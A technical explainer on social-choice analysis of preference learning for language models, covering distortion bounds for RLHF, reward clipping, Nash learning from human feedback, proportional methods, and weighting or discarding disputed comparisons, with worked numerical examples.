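The example also depends on c being almost impossible for the reference policy to produce. If the reference policy instead produces c once in a million responses, with β = 10 and a KL limit of 1, RLHF can raise the probability of c to about 9%. Since c is worth 1 to nearly everyone, this adds far more utility than any shift in probability between a and b, and the distortion falls from 220 to about 1.2.

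To get a distortion of 100 under this limit, c's probability in the reference policy would have to be around 10^(−243). The proof uses an even smaller probability, whose logarithm is below −2e^β, or about −44,000 at β = 10. A limit closer to log 2 leaves less room for c and needs a less extreme mismatch, but the mismatch still has to be very large.

Gölz and colleagues noted that the proof relies on a comparison distribution μ that differs greatly from the reference policy. They left open what happens when the two are the same. In that case, they knew only that the distortion could be at least about β, as it can be without a KL limit. They explained that the problem is hard partly because the sizes of the rewards matter under a KL limit, as well as their order, so the Borda equivalence isn't enough.

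### The 2026 answer

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) examines this question. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The new analysis adds reward clipping, which sets any fitted reward beyond a cut-off to the cut-off value before policy training.

The example shows why clipping can help. The fitted rewards of b and a are about 7.6 and 7.9 points below c's. If a developer clipped the rewards, treating everything more than 5 points below c as exactly 5 points below, a and b would tie. RLHF would then leave them equally likely, so average utility would be at least 0.05 and the distortion at most about 2. But clipping would also have erased the difference if the fit had put a and b in the right order, and more data wouldn't bring it back.

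Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the log density ratio between μ and the reference policy. If a response is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in the reference policy's output, its log ratio is 6.9. If it is a million times as common, the log ratio is 13.8. The paper gives matching upper and lower bounds for several ranges of KL regularisation strength. In a range that it describes as representative, the distortion is

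Θ̃(βB)

The tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. Because B is a logarithm, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold mismatch only doubles the expression. The lower bound means that some populations lose this much from a mismatch even with clipping.

When μ equals the reference policy, clipped RLHF's distortion is O(β). No method can do better than F, which grows like β/2, so clipped RLHF is optimal up to a constant factor. Brodkey and colleagues' result assumes that developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the reference policy, that β is at least 1, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. They note that it matches the growth rate of the best possible guarantee but not its exact value. It therefore doesn't show, for example, that the loss is at most 2.34 at β = log 99.

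### What still stands from 2025

The two results look contradictory, but they make different assumptions:

| | Gölz and colleagues, Theorem 6 | Oko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted rewards | Used as they are | Clipped |
| Mismatch between μ and reference policy | As large as the proof needs | Log ratio of at most B |
| Distortion | At least exponential in β | Order βB in a representative range, order β with no mismatch |

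The two results would be compatible even without the clipping, because the log ratio for c in the proof of Theorem 6 is more than 2e^β, which makes βB exponential in β too. The 2025 theorem is correct for its example, and the 2026 paper explains where the exponential comes from.

The theorem now has narrower implications for RLHF in general than it seemed to have in 2025, when it was reasonable to worry that a KL limit and a varied population might be enough to cause an exponential loss. Oko and colleagues show that with clipped rewards these two conditions aren't enough, and that the mismatch is responsible. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. The proofs can't establish the word "usually", because it depends on how developers collect data.

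The other negative results from 2025 still hold, including the lower bounds that apply without a KL limit. Distortion can also still be unlimited when pairs are correlated, because the new guarantee for matched data requires independent draws.

Theorem 6 applies to DPO as well as to RLHF, but DPO has no separate stage at which a developer could clip the rewards. The favourable result for clipped RLHF therefore doesn't automatically carry over to DPO, even when the data match perfectly.

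### When the comparisons come from the model itself

The standard procedure comes close to the favourable case because the reference policy itself generates the responses that raters compare, which makes the comparisons "on-policy". This means μ and the reference policy are the same, so there is no mismatch in the sense of Oko and colleagues.

A different mismatch then develops during training because the model's responses change while the comparisons stay the same, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama note in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Ultra-DPO* (2026) argues that the reward model must then score more and more responses unlike those it was trained on, and that its errors grow as the responses become less similar. Optimising against those errors can raise the fitted reward while making the responses worse. The distortion proofs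 avoid this problem by assuming enough comparisons to estimate every response's win rates accurately. The problem does arise with real data, and it is one of the usual reasons for the KL penalty.

So the same penalty can reduce one kind of loss and increase another, by forcing the model to choose among responses that the fitted reward has ordered badly. This risk is limited if the comparisons come from the reference policy, because raters then often compare the responses that the policy can easily reach.

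*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates a mismatch in policies from a mismatch in prompts. A developer could sample every response from the right model and still train on prompts that differ from the ones users write. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, so their results don't cover mismatched prompts.

### When the comparisons come from somewhere else

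Developers also reuse older datasets or compare responses from other models, as in part of OLMo 3's training data. These comparisons are off-policy, and B can be large. A response's log ratio is a sum over its tokens (the short pieces of text a model generates one at a time). If two models' log probabilities differ by an average of 0.1 per token, the log ratio for a 500-token response is 50, so one model is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as the other to produce that exact text.

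This probably overstates the problem. Much of the difference may come from wording that users don't care about, and if many paraphrases are equally good for everyone, they can count as one alternative, as Gölz and colleagues treat the copies of c in their proof. The ratio for a whole type of answer, such as a refusal or a numbered list, could be far smaller than the ratio for any one text. But a mismatch between types of answer does matter, and it could arise if a new model hardly ever gives a type that was common in an older model's data.

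Developers could try to correct for the mismatch by weighting the comparisons. For each response in a pair, they would divide its probability under the reference policy by its probability under μ, then multiply the two ratios to get the pair's weight. With unlimited data, this would give the same fit as drawing the pairs from the reference policy. But in the Theorem 6 example, nearly all the weight would fall on comparisons among a and b, which almost never occur, so the estimate would be useless with any realistic amount of data.

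Adding some of the reference policy's own responses to the pool is more practical. In the same example, if about one in every 1,500 responses shown to raters came from the reference policy, raters would compare a and b often enough for a to get the higher Borda score. Detecting such small differences would still take a lot of data, and a less lopsided population might need a larger share. But a developer who reuses an old dataset can reduce this risk by adding some new comparisons between responses that the model is likely to give.

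## Does choosing by head-to-head contests between policies reduce the loss?

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the limit F, the best worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee when each user gives one comparison. It avoids fitting one score per response to conflicting win rates, the step that causes trouble in RLHF. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses at once and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent a majority cycle.

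### A game between two policies

Training then becomes a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each policy produces a response to the prompt, and the pooled win rate between the two responses determines the payoff. If one policy's responses win 55% of the time on average, that player gains 5 points and the other loses 5, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same set of policies. The goal of training is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching policies.

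An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against every permitted rival. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that such a policy exists. No policy can guarantee more than half, because a rival could use the same policy.

Without a KL constraint, this policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras first considered the rule in 1965, and Fishburn proposed it independently and studied it in more detail in 1984. For a small set of responses with known win rates, a developer can compute it by linear programming. The lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and mixes several responses if majorities form a cycle.

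Suppose 40% of raters rank X over Y over Z, 35% rank Y over Z over X, and 25% rank Z over X over Y. If the raters make no mistakes, X beats Y by 65 to 35, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. A policy that always gives the same response therefore loses to some other policy.

Let x, y and z be the probabilities that the mix produces X, Y and Z. Against a rival that always gives X, the mix gains 10 points when it produces Z and loses 15 when it produces Y, so it breaks even if 0.10z = 0.15y. Against a rival that always gives Y, it breaks even if 0.15x = 0.25z. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is 50% X, 20% Y and 30% Z. This mix also breaks even against a rival that always gives Z, so no rival can beat it.

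Borda would pick Y because it has the highest average win rate, but the lottery gives Y the lowest probability. X gets the highest probability because it loses only to Z, and a rival policy that often chose Z would lose heavily to Y.

### Why the loss is at most F

Gölz and colleagues prove the guarantee (Theorem 7) with a single use of the linearization lemma, which bounds a win rate by average utilities:

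p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·U(x) − k·U(y), where k = σ(β) − 1/2

Let π be the equilibrium policy and π\* the permitted policy with the highest average utility. Since π\* is one of the rivals in the game, π wins at least half the time against it. Draw x from π and y from π\*, and average both sides of the lemma. The left side is then at least zero, so

0 ≤ (β/4)·U(π) − k·U(π\*)

Rearranging gives U(π\*) ≤ F·U(π), because F = (β/4)/k. At β = log 99, the loss is therefore at most a factor of 2.34, compared with at least 3.15 in RLHF's worst case. Borda's bound is weaker because Borda compares its winner with the best response only through their results against other opponents, whereas NLHF compares the two policies directly.

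The proof works for any KL limit because the limit applies equally to π, its rivals and π\*. It requires only that the set of permitted policies is closed and convex, so that any mix of two permitted policies is also permitted. Gölz and colleagues note that other measures of distance from the reference policy would therefore also work. With a KL penalty instead of a limit, the guarantee compares the trained policy with the best policy that is no further from the reference policy than the trained one is.

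In the example that makes RLHF's loss exponential, RLHF moves to response b. NLHF would move to response a because a beats b when raters compare them directly, and a is far better on average.

The guarantee also holds however often raters see each pair, as long as every pair appears sometimes. A pair's frequency affects how precisely a developer can estimate its win rate, but not the win rate itself. In the chain of ever-worse responses, if raters mostly compare neighbours, RLHF picks the last of the first four responses, which averages 0.270. The equilibrium policy chooses the first response about 31% of the time, the second 57% and the third 12%. It averages 0.326, and the best possible average is 0.333.

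With limited data, though, response frequencies matter a great deal. Under Gölz and colleagues' bound, halving the frequency of the rarest response roughly quadruples the number of users needed for the same accuracy. In the exponential example, raters compare a and b so rarely that no realistic dataset would show which one wins. A neural preference model could generalise from similar pairs, but its estimates would depend on which pairs it was trained on. Munos and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but expect it to be weaker than for a reward model.

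NLHF's worst-case advantage is also smaller when the comparisons come from the reference policy. Oko and colleagues showed that, in this case, RLHF with clipped rewards comes within a constant factor of F.

### A better worst case can still be a worse result

On the noiseless A, B, C votes, NLHF always picks A, the Condorcet winner. Like majority rule, it therefore does better than Borda if B is a poor compromise, but worse if B is a good one (0.6 versus 0.94).

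The guarantee doesn't cover these votes, because it assumes that people make mistakes at a finite β, and F grows without limit as β rises. But the same thing can happen where the guarantee does apply:

| Choice sharpness | Good compromise: Borda | Good compromise: NLHF | Poor compromise: Borda | Poor compromise: NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | B (best) | B (best) | A (best) | A (best) |
| β = 20 | B (best) | A | B | A (best) |
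| No mistakes | B (best) | A | B | A (best) |

At β = 10, the majority barely prefers A to B, a good compromise, and often votes for B by mistake, so B wins 56% of its comparisons with A. Above about β = 16, these mistakes are too rare for B to win, and NLHF switches to A. At β = 20, NLHF loses a factor of 1.6, well within the limit of 10, but Borda loses nothing on the same votes. A developer who expects most responses to be decent compromises could reasonably prefer Borda despite its weaker guarantee.

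### Randomised answers and sudden switches

In the X, Y, Z example, two people who ask the same question can get different answers even if they want the same thing. This matters little for necklaces, but it would be hard to defend telling one student about a grant but not another in the same position. However, language models already give varied answers, and any fixed response in the example would lose to another by at least 60 to 40.

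*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that the rule suits language models partly because it returns a distribution when people are divided over a few options. But with only two responses, the lottery always picks the one the majority prefers, even if the majority is just 51%. A shift of two percentage points would then switch every answer to the other response. Munos and colleagues say that the equilibrium changes smoothly as the population changes, but their example is a three-way cycle. A KL penalty makes the switch between two responses more gradual. With equal reference probabilities and λ = 0.1, a 51–49 split produces the majority's response only about 52% of the time.

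Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies of an answer can also change the lottery, no matter how similar they are. Exact copies, by contrast, don't affect the answer's total probability.

### The cost of finding the equilibrium

The obvious training method, repeatedly improving the policy against its latest version, can keep returning to the same policies. In the cycle, the best reply to X is Z, the best reply to Z is Y, and the best reply to Y is X. A classical remedy is to train against the average of all past policies, which would require storing and running many copies of a language model.

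Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which needs only the current policy and the reference policy. At each step, it trains the policy against a blend of the two, made by multiplying powers of their probabilities. They prove that after T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

8 / (λ²(T + 1))

For λ = 0.1, reducing this bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. Training may converge faster in practice, but the proof also assumes exact updates to the probability of every response, which isn't possible for text. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) points out that sampling from the blend is hard too.

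*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the idea when the model answers a prompt. In its main experiments, the methods sample 64 responses from a fine-tuned model and compare them using a preference model. This keeps the game small, but the model must generate the extra responses for every prompt.

### Minorities and repeated sampling

When there is a Condorcet winner, unpenalised NLHF gives the minority nothing, even when users can ask for more answers. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that produces k responses and lets each user pick the best. They prove that for some populations, however large k is, samples from the NLHF policy can't guarantee a win rate more than slightly above 50% against every single response (Proposition 4).

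They propose a game with k + 1 players, in which each player tries to produce a response that users prefer to all the others. At a symmetric equilibrium, k samples win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any single response, and no method can guarantee more in general. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short necklace answer and 40% prefer the long one, and that people choose at random between identical answers. NLHF always gives the short answer. In the new game with k = 2, each sample is the short answer 80% of the time, so a pair includes the long answer 36% of the time.

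This helps only if users see several answers. If each person values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, a single sample from the new policy is worth 0.56 on average, compared with 0.6 for NLHF. Training is also harder, because no general proof shows that self-play reaches an equilibrium in games with more than two players.

### Results on real preferences and language models

RLHF and NLHF had almost the same win rate in a test on film preferences. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people and measured how often each method's choice beat a film picked at random. RLHF's choice won 77.8% of the time and NLHF's 77.7%. This measure favours RLHF, because a win rate against random films is a Borda score. NLHF was harder to manipulate. When a group with a shared favourite misreported its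 rankings, that film's probability rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points under NLHF and 5.5 under RLHF.

For language models, much of the evidence comes from automated judges. In the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues, the judge was Google's PaLM 2, and the opponent used in training made a large difference:

| Opponent during training | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| Current policy (plain self-play) | 48.9% |
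| Blend with one-eighth weight on the reference policy | 59.8% |
| Reference policy only | 14.8% |

Munos and colleagues don't claim that NLHF is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models and the quality of those models could explain the gap. But the results show that the choice of opponent can matter more than whether the method uses a game or a reward.

Recent work still relies on automated judgments. *S-SPPO* (2026) uses PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, both to label responses during self-play and to select the final model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* also uses a language model to judge answers.

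*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which studies another game-based method called Direct Nash Optimization, uses the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and reports standard errors of up to 1.9 points for each model's win rate. If two evaluations are independent, a gap of less than about 5 points between them could therefore easily be chance. The study also cautions that, although the benchmark is well known to correlate with Chatbot Arena, nobody has established that correlation for the judge and reference answers the study uses.

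These experiments show that game-based training can produce responses that a judge prefers. They don't test Gölz and colleagues' guarantee, which concerns average utility among people who disagree. The win rate measured by a single judge can rise even when a minority loses more than the majority gains.

### Proportional shares instead of a winner

Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. Pairwise win rates usually aren't enough to determine that share, but they put an upper limit on it. Everyone whose favourite is x prefers it to every other response, so their share can't exceed x's lowest pairwise win rate, u(x). The method makes the probability of each response x proportional to u(x).

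On the A, B, C votes, the worst win rates are 60%, 40% and 0%. These equal the true shares of first choices, so the method produces the same mix as random dictatorship. In the X, Y, Z cycle, the method also matches the shares of first choices exactly, producing X 40%, Y 35% and Z 25% of the time.

The match isn't always exact. In the earlier example where A, B and C are each the favourite of a third of people and everyone ranks D second, D's worst win rate is two-thirds. If people split evenly between the two responses they like least, the method picks D 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. Even so, its average utility is about 0.20, compared with 0.01 for NLHF, which always picks D.

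This approach gives up majority rule. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both always choose a Condorcet winner and guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its share. They add a setting that moves gradually from one goal to the other. In the film test, moving it towards majority rule raised the win rate from 59.9% to 77.8% but lowered the guaranteed fraction of each group's share from 49% to zero.

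The method also treats mistakes as if they were minority preferences. Suppose one response is worth 1 to everyone, 999 others are worth 0, and β = log 99. Each bad response then wins 1% of its comparisons with the good one by mistake, so the bad responses get about 91% of the probability between them. The loss is a factor of 11, and it grows with the number of bad responses. NLHF would always pick the good one. Moving the setting towards majority rule reduces this problem but makes the method less proportional.

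In tests on a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, with simulated groups of raters, the advantage over DPO mostly disappeared. The most proportional version scored 0.54 against DPO's 0.52 when groups wanted different levels of expertise, about the same when they wanted different levels of informativeness, and 0.75 against 0.80 when they wanted different styles. Training has two stages and takes more compute than DPO.

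### Replacing the game with a Markov chain

Koriyama and Liang replace the opponent with a rule for revising the current answer. From response x, the model moves to y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp((p(y, x) − 1/2) / λ)

This version of their rule corresponds to NLHF with a KL penalty of λ. It is more likely to move to a response that more people prefer. Repeating the step gives a Markov chain, in which each move depends only on the current response. The chain's long-run frequencies become the policy, and the distance to them shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step.

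The chain and NLHF give nearly the same policy when a single score almost fits the preferences. In that case, the first step of either method approximately matches RLHF with each response's average win rate as its reward, and the second step adds most of the correction for cycles. This suggests that neither method changes the policy much unless the data contain substantial conflicts that a score can't represent.

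A user can also apply the rule to one answer at a time. In Koriyama and Liang's example, three annotators' rankings form a balanced cycle, so NLHF gives each response a third of the time. An annotator who keeps sampling from NLHF needs three tries on average to get their favourite. If the model follows each response with the one that most annotators prefer to it, the average falls to two.

But the chain compares each new response only with the current one, so it can accept weak responses. On the noiseless A, B, C votes, with equal reference probabilities and λ = 0.1, it produces C 12% of the time, although everyone prefers B to C. C loses to A by only 60 to 40, so the chain fairly often moves from A to C. NLHF with the same penalty produces C about 5% of the time. Koriyama and Liang leave practical implementation and an analysis of the method as a voting rule to future work, and don't prove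 a limit on its distortion.

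## Does giving disputed pairs less weight help?

Giving disputed pairs less weight raises average utility in some populations and lowers it in others, because a close vote doesn't show how strongly each side feels. Unlike NLHF, this remedy keeps a single reward per response and changes only how much each comparison counts in the fit.

Disagreement distorts the fit even when there are only two responses, x and y. Suppose we measure each person's gap in logistic units, as β times the utility of x minus the utility of y. If half of users have a gap of +4 and half have a gap of −2, the average gap is 1. The first half pick x 98% of the time and the second half pick it 12% of the time, so x wins 55% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model with one score per response fits that win rate with a gap of only 0.20, which understates the average gap by a factor of about five.

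The fit can also get the direction wrong. If 30% of users have a gap of +5 and 70% have a gap of −1, the average gap is +0.8 in favour of x. But x wins 48.6% of comparisons, so the fit puts y ahead by 0.055.

The general form comes from a Taylor expansion. For a user with gap g, near the average gap d,

σ(g) ≈ σ(d) + σ'(d)(g − d) + ½σ''(d)(g − d)²

Averaging over users removes the middle term, because deviations from an average cancel out, and turns the squared term into the variance V of the gaps:

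p(x, y) ≈ σ(d) + ½σ''(d) · V

The second derivative σ'' has the opposite sign to d, so to this order disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50%. If half the users have a gap of +2 and half have none, the formula gives a win rate of 68.6%, close to the true figure of 69.0%. If everyone had the average gap of 1, the win rate would be 73.1%. The formula fails when disagreement is severe. If half the users have a gap of +4 and half have a gap of −2, V is 9 and the formula gives 32%, while the true win rate is 55%.

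Lowering a pair's weight can't correct this error directly. The weight multiplies the votes for x and the votes for y equally, so if there is only one pair, the best-fitting gap between the scores of x and y stays the same. Weights matter when no set of scores fits every pair, because they then determine which pairs the scores fit less closely.

### Two answers from the same person

Shirali and colleagues try to correct the error itself. They divide users into types, each with its own Bradley–Terry rewards, and seek the single policy that maximizes average reward across types minus a KL penalty.

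Shirali and colleagues choose the average because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same amount to all of one type's rewards changes none of that type's choices, so it shouldn't change which policy is best. Suppose type 1 values x at 3 and y at 1, while type 2 values x at 0 and y at 1. A developer who wants to maximise the lowest reward would pick y. If type 2's rewards were all five points higher, the same developer would pick x, although the comparisons would be the same. The average favours x both times. Proposition 3.1 shows that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) always gives a consistent answer. Unequal weights would also work, but Shirali and colleagues think they would need a strong justification.

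This argument shows which targets comparisons alone can support, not which is fairest. If everyone's utilities had a known common zero, the argument wouldn't rule out helping the worst-off. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of target a social and policy question, and say a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Unlike the Borda ranking, the average also doesn't depend on which responses raters compare. In a wider analysis of 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing the comparison distribution could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the probability was enough.

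But anonymous comparisons can't identify the order of average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for error-free answers, and it also holds for noisy ones (Proposition 5.1). The usual estimators, which minimise a sum of losses over individual comparisons, can't consistently recover V from anonymous data either (Proposition 5.2).

It is enough to know that two answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues train a second model to predict the chance that one person would make both of two given choices. From it they obtain J, the chance that the same person would pick x over y on two independent occasions. If everyone had the same chance p of picking x, J would equal p². Any excess comes from differences between people, so

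V ≈ (J − p²) / σ'(d)²

The division converts a variance in choice probabilities into a variance in gaps. In the population with gaps of +2 and 0, J is 51.3% and p² is 47.7%, which gives V ≈ 0.94, compared with a true value of 1.

"First-order corrected DPO" then replaces DPO's predicted win rate with

σ(h) + (α/2) · σ''(h) · V

where h is the gap implied by the policy and α sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has α = 0, and the theory suggests α = 1. In the same population, the ordinary fit gives a gap of 0.80 and the corrected fit gives 1.01, very close to the true average.

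The correction does worse on the harder examples. With gaps of +4 and −2, a corrected fit that starts from zero stops at about 0.64, which is better than the uncorrected 0.20 but still well short of the true value of 1. When 30% have a gap of +5 and 70% a gap of −1, the correction moves the fit from −0.055 to about −0.10, further from the true value. The correction pushes the fitted gap away from zero, so it makes the error worse when the fit has the wrong sign.

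With many responses, stretching some gaps more than others can change the order. Shirali and colleagues showed this in an artificial problem with 40 responses arranged in a circle. There were three equally common types, whose favourites were ten steps apart. Average reward was highest near the two outer favourites, but DPO preferred the middle one. With α = 1, corrected DPO preferred the outer two, and larger values of α brought it closer to the best policy.

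Halpern and colleagues describe stronger results for models in which preferences are linear in known features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of user types, so a developer could pursue goals other than the average.

### Counting only unanimous votes

Suppose a developer can ask one member of every type about every pair, and all types are equally common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a type with gap g has odds of e^g of choosing x over y. Multiplying the odds across types gives

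P(all choose x) / P(all choose y) = e^(sum of the gaps)

With gaps of +4 and −2, both types choose x 11.7% of the time and both choose y 1.6% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is e², so the gaps sum to 2 and average 1. This result is exact however strongly the types disagree.

Shirali and colleagues build a version of DPO that gives split votes zero weight and trains only on unanimous ones (Proposition 6.1). With enough data, it finds the best policy for average reward. This is a strong theoretical case for discounting disagreement, but it depends on having a vote from every type of voter. Discarding pairs because a pooled vote is close has no such guarantee.

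Using only unanimous votes discards a lot of data. With gaps of +4 and −2, the two types disagree 87% of the time. With ten types, three with a gap of +5 and seven with a gap of −1, a unanimous vote occurs about once in 10,000 tries. Theorem 6.2 shows that changing the loss can't avoid this if there are more than three types and the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the trained and reference policies. Any such loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore split votes. A developer who wants to use split votes has to accept an approximation, such as the variance correction, or train a reward model for each type and average the results.

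Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-vote loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on conversations from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. They replaced the original labels with choices by three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The table shows how often each method agreed with the true average reward on test pairs:

| Method | One random type labels each pair | All three types agree on each label |
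|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The gain is 4.3 percentage points in both cases, or 368 more test pairs. But to create the unanimous labels, the researchers kept drawing new votes on each pair until all three types agreed. The results in the second column therefore required many more votes, so the experiment doesn't show that the method makes good use of a fixed labelling budget. Real people may also give the same answer every time, in which case a divided panel would never agree.

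### Giving close votes less weight

A simpler approach needs no information about types. The developer multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that shrinks as the vote approaches 50–50.

The A, B, C votes show what this can do. A beats B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C unanimously. Suppose both 60–40 pairs get a quarter of the usual weight. With λ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the results are:

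| Weight on the 60–40 pairs | B's lead over A in reward | Average utility if B is a good compromise | Average utility if B is a poor compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| One quarter | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The unanimous vote now has more influence and pushes B further above C. A has only close victories, so its win over B counts for less in the fit. If the weight on the 60–40 pairs shrinks towards zero, B's lead over A approaches 1.39.

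In this example, giving disputed pairs less weight strengthens Borda's tendency to favour responses that few people rank last, which helps only if B is a good compromise. If each pair has only one label, the developer also has to use similar pairs to estimate how close each vote is.

Halpern and colleagues note that prominent alignment projects often do the opposite, taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which turns a 60–40 split into 100–0. Copeland RLHF, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, does the same and puts A first. So the same 60–40 votes can favour either response, depending on whether the developer gives them less weight or rounds them up to 100–0.

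These weights also differ from the ones Procaccia and colleagues use to counter near-duplicates. Those weights depend on how similar the responses are, not on how people voted.

### The sign estimator

The standard fit weights people unequally as well as pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, represent each user's preferences as a list of weights on a response's features. They show that if the feature differences between paired responses follow a bell curve, the standard fit recovers a weighted average of the users' lists. Each user's weight in that average is the variance of their answers, σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), averaged over pairs, so users who answer almost at random get the most weight and confident users get the least.

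In Aouad and colleagues' setting, a user's total influence on the fit levels off as their preferences get stronger, because their weight eventually becomes inversely proportional to the strength of those preferences. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that the fit ignores the most confident users in the limit. Suppose one user cares about detail with strength 1 and another about warmth with strength 10, and both features vary by one standard unit. A true average would give warmth ten times as much influence as detail, but the standard fit gives it only about 1.9 times as much.

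An alternative, the sign estimator, chooses rewards so that the preferred response gets the higher reward in as many recorded comparisons as possible, without matching the size of each majority. This recovers the order of average utility if users' utility gaps between two responses are symmetric around the average, so that for every user whose gap is a certain amount above the average, another's is equally far below it. The response with the higher average utility then wins more than half of its comparisons with the other.

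If half the gaps are +4 and half are −2, they are symmetric around 1, and the majority picks the better response. The 30–70 population isn't symmetric, and there the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the standard fit. The Pell Grant example is asymmetric in the same way. Symmetry is a common assumption in economic models of choice, but it excludes the small groups with strong preferences that cause the largest losses in average utility.

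The sign estimator indirectly gives close votes less influence. If x beats y with win rate p, ranking y above x adds a loss proportional to |2p − 1|, so reversing a 60–40 vote adds a fifth as much loss as reversing a unanimous one. In the cycle where X beats Y by 65 to 35, Y beats Z by 75 to 25 and Z beats X by 60 to 40, the estimator would reverse the closest vote and rank X over Y over Z. On the A, B, C votes, a single ranking can agree with every majority, so the estimator ranks A first. Down-weighting close votes in the ordinary loss has the opposite effect, because minimizing that loss also involves matching the size of each majority.

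For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated direction shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) with n comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general because the loss changes in jumps, so in practice they replace the jumps with a smooth curve that gets steeper during training. An ordinary convex substitute wouldn't work. The logistic loss, for example, is convex and would bring back the standard fit.

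They tested the method on 200 "digital twins", language-model personas built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response over another in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted feature weights to each persona, treated those weights as the true preferences and simulated choices from them. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from about 63° under the standard fit to 41° under the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the average preference fell from roughly 13% to just under 8%.

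The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry condition, so the method can help without it. But they disagreed only mildly: two personas' chances of preferring a response differed by 10 percentage points on average. When the researchers increased the disagreement by scaling each persona's deviation from the average, the method's advantage grew. But scaling doesn't make preferences more lopsided, so this test provides little evidence about how the method works with a small minority that has strong preferences. An error of 41° is also still large.

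### When disagreement looks like error

Other methods reduce the weight of a comparison because they assume its label is wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and model the probability of the recorded label as

½ + (w − ½) · m

Here m measures how far the model agrees with the label, from −1 for confident disagreement to 1 for confident agreement. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of ½ makes the comparison irrelevant, and a weight of 0 reverses the label.

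Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. A penalty on low weights keeps w at exactly 1 for every label that matches the model's preference or only mildly contradicts it. In the first round, a label loses weight only if the model's preference goes against it by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. The penalty eases as a weight falls, so the weight of a strongly contradicted label can fall to zero over several rounds. Luo and colleagues contrast this with ROPO, an earlier method that can discard a comparison but never reverse it.

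The method works well against flipped labels, the errors it was designed for. When the researchers deliberately flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, the fine-tuned model's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels grew. It was also higher than that of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. This may be because the original labels contained mistakes too, but overriding minority preferences could also raise the win rate.

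It is often impossible to tell from a single label whether it is a mistake. Luo and colleagues prove that, if correct and flipped labels were equally likely, even someone who knew the true gap d between two responses would misclassify a label with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Identifying every flipped label among n comparisons requires gaps of about log n, or roughly 9 for 10,000 comparisons.

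This limit assumes that there is one true preference. If people really disagree, a minority's honest labels look like errors because they contradict the fitted model. In the Pell Grant example, 20% of students prefer a response that mentions the grant, and the fit favours leaving it out by 1.39. If that gap is large enough compared with the spread of gaps in the dataset, the method first reduces the weight of the minority's labels and may then reverse them. Reversing them would turn an 80–20 split into 100–0 and count the students who need the information as votes against mentioning it.

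The risk is greatest when the minority is small and the model can recognise the topic on which the minority disagrees, because the model then confidently contradicts the minority's labels. The method's guarantee doesn't protect against this. It allows label flips to depend on the responses' features, so it doesn't distinguish a consistent minority preference from a consistent labelling error, and reversing the labels counts as success in both cases.

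Ordinary DPO makes a minority's labels easy to flag in this way. In experiments with GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that training widened the reward margins for majority preferences, while the margins for minority preferences stayed negative and fell further.

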